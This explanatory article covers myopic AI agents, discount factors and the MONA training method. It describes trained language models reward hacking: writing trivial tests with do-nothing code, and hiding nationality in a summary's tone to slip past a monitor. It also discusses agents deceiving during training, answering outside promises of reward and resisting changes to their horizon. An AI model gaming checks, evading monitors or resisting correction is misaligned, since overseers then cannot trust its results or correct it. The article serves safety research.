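When gaining influence does reduce immediate reward, an agent with γ = 0 never accepts that loss for the sake of later reward, but one with a small positive γ may. By the condition for a lasting gain, if influence reduces reward by 0.1 once and adds 1 on every later step, the agent benefits from seeking it at any γ above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The table gives the critical discount factor for other losses and delays, always with a gain of 1 per step once the gain begins.

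| Cost now | Gain starts at step 1 | Gain starts at step 10 | Gain starts at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.983 |

A γ of 0.4 rules out every investment in the table except the one with the smallest initial sacrifice and the shortest delay. A low γ also protects less when the possible gain is larger. If giving up 1 unit of reward now lets the agent collect 1,000 on every later step, any γ above about 0.001 makes the influence worth seeking.

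An agent can gain lasting influence without planning to, through a series of small sacrifices that each bring a quick return. Suppose that once per step it can give up 0.1 reward to increase its reward by 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.1, each increase is worth 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, which is more than the 0.1 given up, so the agent makes the trade every time. After 100 trades it earns 100 per step, although its effective horizon is only 1.1 steps.

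An agent with a low discount factor also gives little weight to distant harm. With γ = 0.5, a penalty of 1,000 at step 10 is worth −0.98 now, so the agent will accept it for an immediate reward of 1. Someone with longer-term plans could therefore recruit such an agent with a small immediate reward.

### Agents that care only about the present episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways that even an agent that gives no weight to later episodes might not press the button. One is superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike will choose alike. If every agent in the series presses, each receives 1 for pressing and −10 because its predecessor pressed, a total of −9. If none presses, each receives 0. An agent will therefore not press if it reasons as if its own choice determines its predecessor's.

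The agent defined by the Bellman equation does not reason this way. Its predecessor has already acted, so pressing adds 1 whether or not the −10 is coming. Whether γ = 0 produces the intended behaviour therefore depends on the agent's decision theory, its rule for judging what its choices bring about. The post suggests looking for a decision theory that refuses such bargains with other versions of the agent. Causal decision theory, which considers only the effects an action causes, meets most of the requirements, but it implies that the agent should rewrite itself to use another theory that yields more reward.

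Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. In another version, the button takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. This is ordinary behaviour for γ = 0 in a POMDP whose hidden state includes the date. The post's concern is that an agent unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

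An agent that values only immediate reward may also be rewarded for the wrong thing. If it is rewarded immediately for not pressing the button, it will not press it. For any sequence of actions, some reward function makes an agent with γ = 0 carry it out, so myopia alone is never enough to show that an agent is safe. According to the post, the most worrying goals of this kind are unlikely to arise in practice, because they are more complicated than the goals designers usually train for.

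### The discount factor used in training

The safety argument concerns the γ in the agent's own objective. In reinforcement learning, a designer sets the γ of a training process that adjusts a policy to earn more discounted reward, but the trained system may pursue a different objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

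*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, where the agent's reasoning gives no weight to later reward. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. The difference can be hard to detect because training episodes are usually independent. If nothing an agent does in one episode affects the next, an agent that cares about later episodes has no reason to act differently from one that does not. The button links the episodes, which reveals the difference.

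In the comments on the post, one contributor expects that it will be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce myopic cognition by rewarding myopic behaviour. The contributor would prefer training that inspects how the agent reasons, but adds that this requires a better understanding of what myopic reasoning looks like. Another commenter is more hopeful about the puzzles involving other versions of the agent, arguing that common training methods already favour refusing the bargains in these puzzles if the training includes similar situations.

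Even within training, "myopic" can mean several things. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 blog post, argues that training a language model to predict the next word improves accuracy over the whole sequence, and that the model's internal processing takes later words into account, so the model does not have γ = 0. The training is "consequence-blind" because the text already exists and the model's predictions cannot change it. When a model's outputs cannot affect its data, it cannot gain influence at any γ. The post notes that this protection breaks down when developers train models on AI-generated text.

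### Whether a short horizon is natural or stable

Critics doubt that a capable agent would have a short horizon. Even an agent with short-term goals has to understand objects and plans that last much longer, since a rock it handles now will still be there next year. They argue that an agent that learns to achieve near results also learns the skills to achieve distant ones, and that nobody knows how to train an agent to think about the distant future without making it care about that future.

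Defenders reply that an agent can know about the future without valuing it. Many intelligent people are short-sighted, and one can imagine a machine that always prefers one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. The POMDP model supports this point, since an agent with any γ can hold accurate beliefs about the distant future. Critics can accept that a well-informed but short-sighted agent is possible and still doubt that training would produce one, and the formal model cannot settle whether it would.

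Even if training produced a short horizon, the agent might not keep it. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to future reward, so it would not give up any immediate reward to stop someone from raising its γ. An agent with a small positive γ has a reason to resist the change, but would give up very little immediate reward to do so.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a system that wants only something narrow, such as reward or continued deployment, could acquire larger aims. These might arise by chance, from an unusually ambitious task, or from reflection after training, when seeking reward no longer makes sense. If the system has a lasting memory, this might need to happen only once.

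A February 2026 post by Redwood Research discusses promises of reward from far outside the training process, such as a hostile state claiming that it will later reward an AI system for helping it now. Redwood considers it "worryingly likely" that reward-seeking systems would respond. A low γ would protect against such an offer if the agent counts the promised reward as a later one, but not if the agent cares about the final score for its present action, which someone could revise years afterwards.

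These are predictions about systems that might be built, and the posts support them with arguments about incentives rather than measurements of any system's discount factor.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether a short horizon in training can prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on multi-step hacks, where at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

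$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Training with this objective is equivalent to using γ = 0. The approval replaces the Bellman equation's second term, so foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from later rewards.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the future under the best policy, the agent behaves optimally over the whole task. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not limit how far ahead the agent's actions are useful, but training then rewards the early steps of a plan for their later results only through the approval.

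Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first two, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, each task had two steps, and both methods used the same rewards.

In the programming environment, the model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Each method had ten training runs.

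In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

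Over five runs, MONA reached about 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded it without alerting the monitor. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

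The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box first, the agent can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. For most of these tests, Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy exactly and varied its horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

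They also trained neural networks in this environment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data from these runs, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced hacking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also removed the hack from a network that had already learned it, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

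These experiments set a cutoff on the horizon and did not test small positive discount factors. Heath's version of the code uses γ = 1 and makes training myopic by cutting the agent's experience into short episodes. A cutoff is not the same as a low γ, so the results at a horizon of one step apply to γ = 0 but not to γ = 0.3. The experiments measured particular hacks in small environments, not whether the agents sought influence outside the task or what discount factor, if any, the trained models used in their own reasoning.

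### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA gives up some performance because the agent will not learn good plans that its overseer does not understand and so cannot approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which MONA would probably not have found. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. If the approval reflects how an expert would continue the task, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems then in use, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

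Whether myopic training prevents the hack also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In a further loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on how that decision turned out. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed copy, so the hack returned even though training was still myopic. When approval depends on real outcomes, it brings the distant reward into the present step, which undoes the effect of γ = 0.

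MONA cannot prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A shorter horizon does not always reduce hacking, because an agent may take the first step of a hack for its immediate reward and then be in a position to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues show how irregular the effect of the horizon can be with an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

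In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding competitively, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no stable hack, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents one.

Heath's follow-up replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from a program that learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. The program estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and subtracted the probability that it was part of a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

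Heath attributes the low score to too little training. This run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, so an agent that rarely manages the simpler task would be unlikely to hack under any kind of approval.
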